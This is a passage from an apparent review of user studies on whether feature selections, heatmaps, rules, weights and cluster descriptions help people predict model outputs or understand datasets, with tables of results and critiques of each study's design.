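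In the image test, sixteen graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning saw digits with four highlighted patches and rated from 0 to 5 how well the patches captured the key characteristics of the digit. The test did not measure whether the patches helped them predict the classifier's output. VIBI averaged 3.53, saliency 3.45, L2X 1.94 and LIME 1.37. Each method was rated on 100 images, by about four students per image. VIBI scored higher than saliency on six of the ten digits and lower on the other four. Bang and colleagues report no significance test for the small overall difference between the two.

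These ratings measure whether the patches matched the students' own ideas about digits, not whether the network used them. None of the students had to predict an output, so the digit scores can't be compared with the review scores.

Another difficulty is that VIBI and L2X only dim the unselected patches during training instead of removing them. In an automated test in the same paper, the program trained alongside each selector reproduced the classifier's output for about 95% of digits when the unselected patches were dimmed. When Bang and colleagues removed those patches completely, the figure fell to 77.5% for VIBI and 65.0% for L2X. Much of the information had therefore come from patches that a person looking at the selection would not see.

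### Larger studies with photographs

Most of the larger studies used heatmaps, which color each part of a photograph by its attribution score. The brightest areas serve as a feature selection. A common method, Grad-CAM, finds the areas where a network's last layers contain the most evidence for a particular class.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested several heatmap methods with 1,150 participants. People studied photographs with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for new photographs. The researchers compared them with people who had studied the photographs and outputs without heatmaps. The answer depended on the task:

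- One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background. Heatmaps helped people predict its outputs.
- Another sorted leaves into classes that people without training find hard to tell apart. Heatmaps helped here too, though less.
- The third distinguished two kinds of fox from ImageNet, and the aim was to understand when it failed. No heatmap method gave people a clear advantage.

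Heatmaps seemed to work in the husky test but not in the fox test, so a researcher who ran only one of the two would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose. All three tests used the same methods, so the difference must come from the tasks.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people decide when to rely on a classifier, using two tasks and nearly 1,000 participants. In the agreement task, people saw one output with its explanation and rated their confidence that the output was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for several possible outputs and tried to pick the correct output. The explanations included Grad-CAM heatmaps and the matches that some networks make between parts of the photograph and parts of training images.

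Explanations tended to make people believe the output even when it was wrong, and people had trouble using them to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. We should expect this if a classifier usually uses the right object in the image. When a network mistakes one species of bird for another, the heatmap may still highlight the bird's head and wings, just as it would for a correct answer, so someone who takes a sensible region as evidence of a correct output will trust the mistake.

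*The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) measured how accurately people and a classifier made decisions together. On ImageNet photographs, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. Highlighting a region can therefore fail to improve a decision even when the classifier is good at the task. Because the study measured joint accuracy, it doesn't directly show whether people could predict the classifier.

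### Comparing explanations with a grid of outputs

People can also learn about a classifier by looking at many of its outputs. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations work better. They created images of two imaginary animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs usually points inward on a Peeky and outward on a Stretchy.

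In some images the legs are in between, and in those images the researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. They also made the blocks of clear Peekies mostly cubic and those of clear Stretchies mostly round. Background color and body posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

A network trained on these images reached 96.7% accuracy. To find out which attributes it used, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute of an image at a time. Changing the leg position reversed the output 41.7% of the time, changing the animal's color 7.1%, and changing the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background reversed it 2.6% of the time, but in no consistent direction. The right answers were therefore that the network used leg position, color and block shape, but not background or posture.

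The main study had 240 participants, all with academic degrees, who watched three tutorial videos and passed comprehension tests. Each person saw about the same number of images in one of three formats:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- Counterfactuals showed the same animal changing gradually in ways that moved the output from one class to the other.
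- Concepts were five patterns of internal activity that an automatic method had found, each shown as highlighted regions on example images.

Participants then said whether each attribute was relevant to the network. The table shows how many were right, where random answers would score 50%.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
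| Animal color | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background color | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People shown highlighted concepts did worse than guessing. About 81% of them thought the background was relevant, although the network barely used it, and only 46% thought leg position was relevant, although it mattered most. The difference from the baseline was significant (P < 0.001).

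Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the baseline overall (P = 0.44). They made leg position and color easier to identify but led more people to think that the background mattered. The background changed slightly as the animal changed, and some participants took this to mean that it was relevant. To show people that a classifier ignores a feature, a counterfactual has to keep that feature constant.

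After the study, Sixt and colleagues excluded people whose written answers were copied or showed that they had badly misunderstood the task. This removed nine people from the baseline group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If the explanations caused some of the confusion, these exclusions made the explanations look better in the comparison than they were.

The test was also deliberately hard for highlighted regions, because color and shape occupy the same part of the image and leg position depends on the relation between distant parts. Sixt and colleagues had predicted that concepts would do worse than the baseline for this reason. The five concepts were only weakly correlated with the network's output (r between 0.21 and 0.34), so the choice of concepts may explain part of the failure. The study did not test ordinary heatmaps such as Grad-CAM.

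### Where the network looked, but not what it saw

The leading explanation for these mixed results, which Colin, Fel and colleagues also offer, is that a highlighted region shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not which properties of that part mattered. For example, a participant in Sixt and colleagues' study saw that the animal was highlighted and the background was not, but wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation".

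Suppose a classifier distinguishes huskies from malamutes, two similar breeds of sled dog. The heatmap highlights the head every time:

| Photograph | Ears | Eyes | Highlighted region | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | Close together | Blue | Head | Husky |
| Dog 2 | Far apart | Brown | Head | Malamute |
| Dog 3 | Close together | Brown | Head | ? |

The classifier will output "husky" for Dog 3 if it uses the spacing of the ears, and "malamute" if it uses eye color. The heatmaps fit both rules, so someone who has studied them carefully still has to guess. They do rule out the legs and the snow, but a person who already assumed that the classifier used the dog's face learns nothing from that.

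The output for Dog 3 would show which of these two rules is right, with or without a heatmap. This may be why a plain grid of outputs was so hard to improve on. A grid lets people compare animals that share one property but differ in another, while a heatmap marks the same place on all of them.

A sharper heatmap would sometimes help. If it highlighted only the eyes, people could reject the rule about ears, but they still wouldn't know whether the classifier used the eyes' color or shape. Selected words are less ambiguous. When a selector picks "boring" from a film review, the reader sees exactly which word it picked, though the word's effect on the output may still be unclear.

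One remedy is to show people what a region has in common with other images. The part-matching networks that Kim and colleagues tested do this by placing a region of the new photograph next to a similar region from a training image. But a network may measure similarity differently from how people judge it. A person might notice that two wings are both red when the network matched their stripes, and still wouldn't know which property of the region the network used.

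In their 2026 study of sparse autoencoders, Colin, Oliver and Serre showed people both what activated a feature and where it was active. But participants only had to predict a location, so the study didn't test whether the extra information would help with a task like the one about foxes, where people had to predict the output.

### When location is the clue

Sometimes people only need to know which part of an image a classifier uses, and highlighted regions can show them that. If a classifier labels an animal a wolf because there is snow behind it, a heatmap that highlights the snow but not the animal rules out the fur, ears and eyes. People can then predict that a husky in the snow will be labeled a wolf. They don't need to know whether the classifier responds to the snow's whiteness or its texture unless they have to make predictions about sand or fog.

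The husky result from Colin, Fel and colleagues fits this explanation. The failure with foxes fits too, if the classifier used the same parts of both kinds of fox. Handwritten digits are also a favorable case. A patch of a digit contains little except the presence or absence of a stroke, so people can learn most of what there is to know from the locations of the important patches. A selector that works well on digits may therefore be much less useful on photographs.

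The regions must also be precise enough to distinguish between the features the classifier might be using. In Sixt and colleagues' study, the highlighted concepts should at least have helped people rule out the background. But the method divided each image into only 8 × 8 cells, and one participant complained that at least the entire animal was highlighted in every image.

Auditing a classifier with heatmaps is difficult because many important biases are not in the background. Sixt and colleagues point out that race and gender overlap in photographs of faces. An auditor can't tell from a heatmap that highlights the face which of them a classifier is using, if either. They also mention Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, whose users discovered from its outputs that it favored white people over people of color.

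## Do fewer or clearer columns help people understand a model of tabular data?

Selecting columns avoids the main problem with highlighting image regions, because people don't have to guess which property of a loan application a column like "existing debt" refers to. In experiments on apartment prices, people predicted a model's outputs much better when they saw its weights for two columns than for eight. But this didn't improve their own price estimates, and people who could see the weights were often worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Other researchers found that people prefer explanations with clearer columns, but didn't test comprehension. People who see only five or six columns also tend to ignore some of them on their own.

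### Two columns or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood with a linear model's help. Their first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, in five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model that used either two columns (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth had no model.

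Everyone saw the same apartments, with the values of all eight columns. The eight-column model had the same weights for bathrooms and floor area as the two-column model, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the four groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. The two-column model used only two columns, so the shorter list left nothing out, unlike the two-column global selection in the loan example, which omits three columns that the lender's model uses.

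Participants practiced on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The 2021 version of the paper gives the average results for the first ten, which were ordinary apartments:

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's prediction | Error in own estimate of the price |
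|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight columns, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two columns, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight columns, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People predicted the model's output best when it used two columns and they could see both weights (p < 0.001). Seeing the weights reduced their error by $74,000 for the two-column model, but the group that saw eight weights did worst. Showing people more of how a model works can therefore make its output harder to predict if they have to multiply and add eight numbers in their heads.

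The better predictions did not lead to better estimates. The model was more accurate than the participants, so staying close to it would have helped them. People with two visible weights stayed no closer to the model than people with eight hidden ones (p = 0.5), and the two groups' own estimates were about equally accurate. The group with two visible weights did report more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

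A second experiment, with 750 new participants, used prices divided by ten in case New York prices had confused people. The average error in guessing the model's prediction was $12,000 for the group with two visible weights and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the other groups. The difference in confidence was no longer significant.

### Predicting a mistake without correcting it

The last two apartments in each experiment tested whether people would correct the model when it was badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. The apartment had no real price, but the researchers were confident that the prediction was much too high, so lower estimates were better.

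| Model | Average estimate, first experiment | Average estimate, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two columns, visible weights | $1.48 million | $146,000 |
| Eight columns, visible weights | $1.38 million | $136,000 |
| Two columns, hidden weights | $1.36 million | $132,000 |
| Eight columns, hidden weights | $1.25 million | $122,000 |

People who could see the weights stayed closer to the mistaken prediction in both experiments (p = 0.003 and p < 0.001). The averages were also higher with two columns than with eight, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the number of columns had no strong effect on whether people corrected the mistake.

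The other unusual apartment was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction. But people who could see the model's weights made estimates further from the true price than people who used the model with its weights hidden, and the estimates of people with no model were closer than either group's.

These results suggest that someone who can predict a model's output doesn't necessarily judge it well. A participant who knows that each bathroom adds $350,000 can work out that the model will give the three-bathroom apartment a very high price. To see that the price is wrong, the participant also has to know that a third bathroom adds little to a small one-bedroom home, which isn't in the model's weights. The shorter model's two columns didn't include the number of bedrooms, but participants could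 still see it on the screen. Many explanations show only the selected columns, which would have hidden the best clue that the price was wrong.

### Why visible weights got in the way

One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who could simulate the model well had a high number in front of them. People who couldn't see the weights often assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were lower. The weights may also have distracted people from the apartment itself.

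In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model, then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who could see the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. That fits both explanations, because participants had already studied each apartment and were looking at their own first estimate instead of a guess about the model.

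The fourth experiment separated the two. All 800 participants had the two-column model, and none were asked to guess its prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Participants who could see the model's weights again stayed closer to its mistaken predictions. When a message warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, they moved further from the model's predictions, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant.

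This supports the idea that the weights drew attention away from the apartment, although the researchers did not measure where people looked. Cutting the list to two columns did not prevent the problem. A warning about unusual inputs improved people's judgment more than a short explanation did.

The visible weights did help the researchers themselves, who saw from them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the invented apartments accordingly. An auditor with time to look for weaknesses may therefore benefit from weights that distract someone pricing one apartment after another. The experiments covered only one kind of model, one topic and participants without special expertise. The main evidence about mistakes comes from apartments with too many bathrooms.

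### Rules that state where they apply

A list of columns and weights doesn't show which other cases it applies to. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) tried to solve this problem with rules. An anchor is a set of conditions on the input under which the model nearly always gives the same output, whatever the values of the other features. It is a per-example selection, but it gives each selected column's value or range as well as its name.

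Two quantities describe a rule A that explains the model's output f(x) on input x:

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for a random input z that satisfies A

coverage(A) = probability that a random input z satisfies A

The user sets a minimum precision, such as 95%, according to the documentation of Alibi, a software library that includes the method. The program then looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach this precision. Because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, the program searches for a good rule instead of checking them all.

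Suppose the lender wants to explain why it refused Ana, who has four missed payments and $40,000 of debt. The figures in this table are made up:

| Rule | Applicants it covers | Share of them refused |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 missed payments | 25% | 84% |
| At least 4 missed payments | 10% | 97% |
| At least 4 missed payments and at least $40,000 of debt | 1% | 99% |

With a minimum precision of 95%, the program would choose the second rule. The first has too many exceptions, and the third covers fewer applicants than necessary. A clerk who knows the second rule can predict that the lender will refuse another applicant with five missed payments, and can see that the rule doesn't cover Ben, who has missed only one. Ana's SHAP values would not show the clerk how many missed payments are enough for a refusal.

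In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted how a model would behave on new inputs with higher precision and less effort than people who saw no explanation or linear explanations like LIME's. But higher precision doesn't always mean better prediction overall. If the clerk makes predictions only for applicants covered by Ana's rule, 97% of those predictions will be right, but the clerk will make no prediction for the other 90% of applicants. With weights, the clerk can make a prediction for everyone, even where that prediction is unreliable. This may be one reason Hase and Bansal, who measured accuracy, found that people did better on tables with LIME than with Anchors.

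Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about photographs. They cut the model's possible answers from 1,000 to five to avoid overwhelming participants, according to seminar slides on *Anchors* from the University of Cambridge. This raised the chance of a correct random guess from 0.1% to 20%. The change made the task easier whether or not people saw an explanation, so it didn't necessarily favor anchors, but the test provides little evidence about whether people could predict the full model's answers.

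### Choosing columns that people say they understand

*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding out, before training a model, which columns people understand. People fill in a questionnaire called the Feature Understandability Scale, rating their own understanding of each column from 1 to 5. It has eight or nine questions, depending on whether the column contains numbers or categories. The questions cover what the column means, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. A column's score is the average rating.

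*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (October 2026), by the same team, tested the idea on people. One dataset was used to predict which telecom customers would switch companies, and the other to predict who smoked from medical measurements. About 30 people rated each column.

The researchers then made two selections of five columns for each dataset. The "informative" selection contained the five columns most useful for prediction. For the "clearer" selection, they took the eight or nine most useful columns and kept the five with the highest understandability scores.

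| | Telecom, informative | Telecom, clearer | Medical, informative | Medical, clearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | Tenure, online backup, online security, tech support, contract | Internet service, tech support, total charges, monthly charges, contract | Gtp, serum creatinine, height, gender, hemoglobin | Height, age, gender, hemoglobin, weight |
| Average understandability | 3.96 | 4.16 | 3.54 | 3.79 |
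| Balanced accuracy | 75.35% | 75.25% | 75.40% | 75.54% |

Choosing clearer columns barely changed balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on each of the two classes. Choosing only five columns may have lowered it more, at least for the medical data. A model with all 24 medical columns averaged 83.1%, about 7.5 points more than either short version, even though the researchers had not tuned its settings. For the telecom data, the untuned model with all 19 columns averaged 73.3%, so the shorter lists do not appear to have lowered accuracy.

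A program turned SHAP scores for the five columns into a short text. For example, it might explain that the model expected a customer to leave because of a monthly contract and above-average charges. Fifty-nine people rated such texts one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The clearer version scored 1.03 points higher for the telecom data (p = 0.17) and 0.08 points higher for the medical data (p = 0.85). The 95% confidence intervals rule out an advantage of more than about 2.5 points for telecom and 1 point for medical, so any effect on these ratings was probably small, though the team suggests that the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

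Another 60 people saw the two versions side by side and chose the one they understood better. The estimated probability of choosing the clearer version was 64.5% for the telecom data (95% confidence interval 55.3% to 72.8%) and 71.6% for the medical data (59.3% to 81.3%). A forced choice can reveal a preference too slight to affect separate ratings, which may be why the results differ.

The preference is easy to believe, since most people know what weight is but not what Gtp is. But participants didn't have to predict an output or answer a question about the model, and the team leaves such tests to future work. Even a familiar column such as height can leave readers unsure which prediction it supports, like "problems" in the product reviews.

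The two texts in each pair also described different models, because the researchers trained a new model for each selection. The advantage is that each model used only its five columns, just as the apartment model used only its two. But the method can't make an existing model easier to understand. If a lender's model already relies on an obscure column, an explanation that named a clearer column instead would be false.

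### People make their own selections

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs. Each case had only five columns, which for wines were acetic acid, sulfur dioxide, acidity (pH), sulphates and alcohol.

Participants who saw no explanation still tried to work out which of the five columns affected the output and ignored the rest, in effect making their own global selection. Their reasons could be poor. One participant decided that acidity was probably unimportant after comparing a case with the previous one.

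Other participants saw importance scores, which show how much each column supported the model's output but not what that output was. Some looked only at the columns with the highest scores and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values, so they used a different selection of columns for each case. Others added up the scores and tried to remember which way each column pushed the output. A few looked for patterns in the scores alone, which is a mistake because a column's score depends on its value.

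A third version showed attributions, with red and blue bars for the two possible outputs. Everyone who saw these judged whether there was more red or more blue. The display contained all five columns, but people usually looked only at the longest bars and considered the shorter ones when the totals were close.

The researchers then tested 335 people online, after excluding 165 who failed a comprehension check. Participants trained on ten cases per session with feedback and then predicted outputs for new cases, with and without explanations. The table shows how often they were right.

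| Information | Income | Forest type | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions in training and test | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Importance scores in training and test | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Attributions in training only | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance scores in training only | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| No explanations | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

The first row is a clear case of label leakage. People learned to read the answer from the colors without learning how the model worked, and on the forest data their accuracy fell from 94.7% to 56.6% without the bars.

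The third and fourth rows are better evidence of understanding. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that people trained with explanations significantly outperformed those who never had any, though the pattern varied by dataset. Their detailed results support this in only one of six comparisons, for importance scores on the wine data. The differences of 5 and 11 points on the income data were not significant. Only about one in seven participants, or about 16 people per dataset, was assigned to the group without explanations, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

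The team also built computer models of the strategies and fitted them to people's answers. According to these fits, people ignored the importance scores in 22% to 35% of the sessions where they had them. The computer models could use one to four of the five columns, and using more did not consistently make them more accurate. Because of that limit, the fits can't rule out that people sometimes used all five. The evidence that people narrow down the columns comes from what the 20 students said.

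### Three weights, six weights or a decision tree

In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), the same team compared longer and shorter explanations directly. The 340 participants predicted a neural network's outputs for wines or mushrooms, each described by six columns. Some saw a linear model that approximated the network using three or six weights. Others saw a decision tree with two or three levels of branching questions, such as whether a wine's alcohol content is above 11%. A third group alternated between the two kinds of explanation.

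The shorter versions made no significant difference. The earlier think-aloud study suggests why. Participants who saw weights said they focused on the columns with large effects and dismissed those with small ones. One person looked mainly at a mushroom's height and width. If people with six weights already use only two or three, removing the others saves them little. But the groups were again small, with about 28 people for each combination of explanation, length and dataset. The researchers also chose cases so that every explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time. In practice, an approximation with three weights might agree less often than one with six, and people who relied on it would make more mistakes.

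The kind of explanation mattered more than its length. On mushrooms, people who could see the explanation were right 78.7% of the time with the tree and 65.6% with the weights. When they had to rely on memory, accuracy with the tree fell to 63.9% and its advantage disappeared. On wines, accuracy with the tree was 74.8% when people could see it and 63.9% from memory, compared with 72.3% from memory with the weights. Seeing the weights rather than remembering them made no significant difference on either dataset.

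A decision tree selects columns for each example. To follow one example through a two-level tree, a person needs at most two columns, and the tree shows which one to check next. This saves effort as long as the tree is visible. Once it is hidden, people have to remember the questions, their order and the exact thresholds, and some participants confused one threshold with another. Weights are easier to use when only partly remembered, because someone who remembers only that alcohol counts strongly in a wine's favor can still make a reasonable guess.

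Participants also tried to reverse the network's output by changing one column. On wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time after learning the weights and 26.8% after learning the tree. There was no significant difference on mushrooms. People who know which side of a threshold a wine falls on still do not know how far the network's own boundary is from that threshold. Those who had learned the tree tended to make smaller changes, probably because they were trying to move a value just past a threshold.

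### When a shorter list saves effort

In the apartment experiments, showing people two weights instead of eight halved their error, but showing three instead of six made no detectable difference for wines and mushrooms. The difference between the tasks may explain this. To predict a price, people have to add up the contributions of all the columns, and every omission changes the total. When they predict which of two classes a model will choose, they often need to know only which side has the larger contributions, so they can skip the small ones.

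In the loan example, Ana's missed payments and debt take 40 points from her score, while all the other columns together add only 3. A clerk can ignore those other columns when predicting whether the lender will refuse her, but needs them to predict her exact score of 13, because the first two columns alone would give the wrong total. A shorter list helps people predict a model's exact output only if the model itself uses fewer columns, as the two-column apartment model did.

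A selection should also help more when people can't easily tell which columns to ignore. Readers who see all the weights can find the large ones themselves, but the students who saw no explanation had to guess and sometimes guessed badly. The benefit might grow with the number of columns. In a simulation, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that their computer models became less accurate as the number of columns rose to nine, unless the models had attributions. The researchers present this as a hypothesis to test on people. None of the human studies here asked participants to work with more than eight columns, and many real tables have dozens.

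## Do selected features help people understand a dataset?

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which people sorted recipes into groups. They were right more often when they saw a typical recipe from each group than when they saw a short list of features, the group's most probable ingredients. Newer methods can find readable patterns in hundreds of thousands of documents. Researchers usually rate these patterns as clear and helpful, but have rarely tested whether reading them helps people understand the dataset better.

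Researchers can test how well people understand a dataset by asking them to sort new examples into the right groups or to say which patterns hold in examples they haven't seen. Neither task requires people to predict a model's output.

### A typical example and the features that define it

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014) presented a method, BCM, that sorts unlabeled examples into clusters of similar examples. BCM describes each cluster with a prototype, the real example that best represents it, and with the few features that define the cluster. In a collection of recipes, it found a chili cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose defining ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato.

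BCM assumes that a random process produced the data, and a program searches for the clusters, prototypes and features that best fit the real examples. In this process, each feature of an example comes from one of the clusters. When cluster s supplies feature j, each possible value v has this weight:

g(v) = λ × (1 + c × 1[feature j is selected for cluster s, and v is the prototype's value])

λ and c are constants, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the examples are cartoon faces in three colors and the prototype is green. In one of their illustrations, Kim and colleagues set λ to 1 and c to 50. If color is a selected feature, green has a weight of 51 and the other two colors have a weight of 1 each, so on average 51/53 of the cluster's faces, or 96%, will be green. If color isn't selected, each color has the same weight and an average share of one third.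 A selected feature is therefore one on which nearly all members of the cluster match the prototype.

Examples can also match in what they lack. When Kim and colleagues applied BCM to handwritten digits, some of the selected pixels were blank. For example, a blank area on the left helps distinguish a 7 from a 9, which would have part of its loop there.

### Sorting recipes by their ingredients

Kim and colleagues asked 24 people to assign each recipe to one of four to six clusters. Participants saw the recipe's ingredients, but not its name or instructions. Each person sorted eight recipes using BCM's descriptions of the clusters and eight using descriptions from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method that calculates how probable each feature is in each cluster. Half used BCM first.

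Participants saw all the ingredients of the prototype for each BCM cluster, and an equally long list of the most probable ingredients for each LDA cluster. Kim and colleagues reran LDA until they could recognize the true clusters in its output, which made the comparison fairer to LDA.

People chose the right cluster 85.9% of the time with BCM and 71.3% with LDA (χ² = 12.15, p < 0.001). They took about 32 seconds per question with either method. Treating all 384 answers as independent gives the χ² value above. The answers came from only 24 people, so the p-value may overstate the evidence, but a difference of almost 15 points is large.

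However, the participants never saw which features BCM had selected. They saw the whole chili recipe, without any sign that beer, chili powder and tomato defined the cluster. LDA's list was closer to a feature selection, and people did worse with it, possibly because the ingredients of a real recipe belong together, while the most probable ingredients of a cluster may come from several different dishes. The experiment didn't test whether marking the defining ingredients on the prototype would have helped people further or drawn their attention away from other useful ingredients.

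Participants' ratings of the two methods did not differ significantly. Kim and colleagues concluded that people didn't realize they had done better with BCM. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they would have missed the benefit.

### Features that separate the groups

A feature can be typical of a cluster without distinguishing it from others. Most chili recipes contain salt, but so do most pasta recipes. *Mind the Gap* (Kim, Shah and Doshi-Velez, 2015) presents the Mind the Gap Model (MGM), which selects features that clearly separate the clusters.

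MGM selects yes-or-no features, such as whether a recipe contains garlic. It selects a feature if the percentages of each cluster that have it fall into a high group and a low group with a gap between them. A feature found in 95% of one cluster, 90% of another and 5% of a third has such a gap. Shares of 80%, 50% and 20% also vary widely, but the middle cluster is hard to place in either group. MGM models the shares of a selected feature with a probability distribution that has two peaks, one low and one high, and the shares of other features with a distribution that has a single peak.

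MGM also combines features with "and" or "or" to shorten the list. In a made-up dataset of 400 cartoon faces, the vacation faces tended to have hats and sunglasses, the winter faces earmuffs and scarves, and the student faces silly glasses and pencils. MGM reported "hat or sunglasses" as one distinguishing feature and left out face color, which did not differ between the groups. Either hats or sunglasses alone would have identified the vacation cluster, but MGM keeps both so that an expert can explore all the differences.

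For 56 real recipes, MGM reduced 147 ingredients to three combined features. One contained several spices, another basic seasonings such as salt and pepper, and the third savory ingredients such as oil, garlic and shallots. These features distinguish punch from food and brownies from savory dishes, but as the paper describes them, none separates pasta from chili.

Kim and colleagues tested MGM with three experts, using medical data from patients with autism. Each expert saw about 20 diagnoses in each of three formats: a spreadsheet of raw data, clusters from k-means (a standard method), and clusters from MGM. They had to write a two- or three-sentence summary for each. All three said they couldn't summarize the raw data in five minutes, and that MGM's combined features helped them work faster. One strictly preferred MGM. Another was satisfied with both kinds of clusters but found it easier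 to construct a narrative with MGM. The third liked MGM's brevity but worried it might lose information.

Nobody checked whether the summaries were correct, and an easier narrative could still be wrong, especially if the clusters are misleading. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of selecting features from that of combining them, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

### Teaching people where to look

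In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018), Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues taught people to distinguish unfamiliar categories, such as butterfly species, by showing them labeled images with the parts responsible for each label highlighted. On average, these people classified new images more accurately than people taught with existing methods that gave only the label. However, the method also chose which images to show based on how a learner would use the highlights, so the improvement may not have come from the highlights alone.

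Highlighted regions are better suited to this task than to predicting a classifier's output. When a dog's head is highlighted, people can't tell whether the classifier uses the ears or the eyes. But someone learning to tell huskies from malamutes can use either, as long as it distinguishes the two breeds. The highlight leaves the learner less of the image to search, and the labels let them check each guess.

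### Turning documents into named features

Texts don't come with columns of features, as tables do, and an analyst may not know in advance which features to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a program that looks for features of texts that predict an outcome. For example, it can look for features of headlines that predict whether people click on them. It works in three steps.

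The first step turns each text into a list of features, without using the outcome. An existing model converts the text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these embeddings from roughly a thousand features, using only a few for each text.

The second step selects the features that predict the outcome. The program uses a regression called the lasso, which chooses weights β to minimize:

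(1/N) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ × Σⱼ |βⱼ|

N is the number of texts, yᵢ is the outcome for text i, and zᵢⱼ is the activation of feature j on that text. The absolute-value penalty, also used in the elastic net, sets most weights to exactly zero. The program adjusts λ until the desired number of features remains.

The table shows a made-up example with eight headlines and three features. A check mark means the feature is active, and the last column shows whether the headline got more clicks than another headline for the same article.

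| Headline | Feature 17 | Feature 52 | Feature 88 | More clicks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Boy Opened the Door. Nobody Expected This | ✓ | | | Yes |
| Doctors Were Stunned by Her Recovery | ✓ | | | Yes |
| A Stray Dog Just Shocked an Entire Town | ✓ | | ✓ | Yes |
| Will Your Next Water Bill Shock You? | ✓ | ✓ | | No |
| How Much Sleep Do You Need? | | ✓ | | No |
| Would You Adopt This Dog? | | ✓ | ✓ | No |
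| A Photographer's Year in the Arctic | | | | Yes |
| City Council Approves New Bus Lanes | | | | No |

Headlines with feature 17 won 75% of the time, compared with 25% for those without it. Headlines with feature 52 never won, compared with 80% for those without it. Headlines won half the time with or without feature 88. If the analyst asks for two features, the lasso keeps 17 and 52.

In the third step, a language model names the selected features. It reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes how the two groups differ. It might name feature 17 "mentions being surprised or shocked" and feature 52 "asks the reader a question". HypotheSAEs generates three names for each feature, uses a second language model to label other texts with each name, and keeps the name whose labels best match the feature's activations.

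### When a name can stand in for a feature

An analyst reads the name, not the activations, so a predictive feature is of little use if its name describes something else. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much predictive power a name can lose. They measured predictive power with the separation score, which is the difference between the average outcome for texts with and without the feature. For feature 17 in the table, it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, the name's score can differ from the feature's by at most:

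(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the feature and without the named concept)

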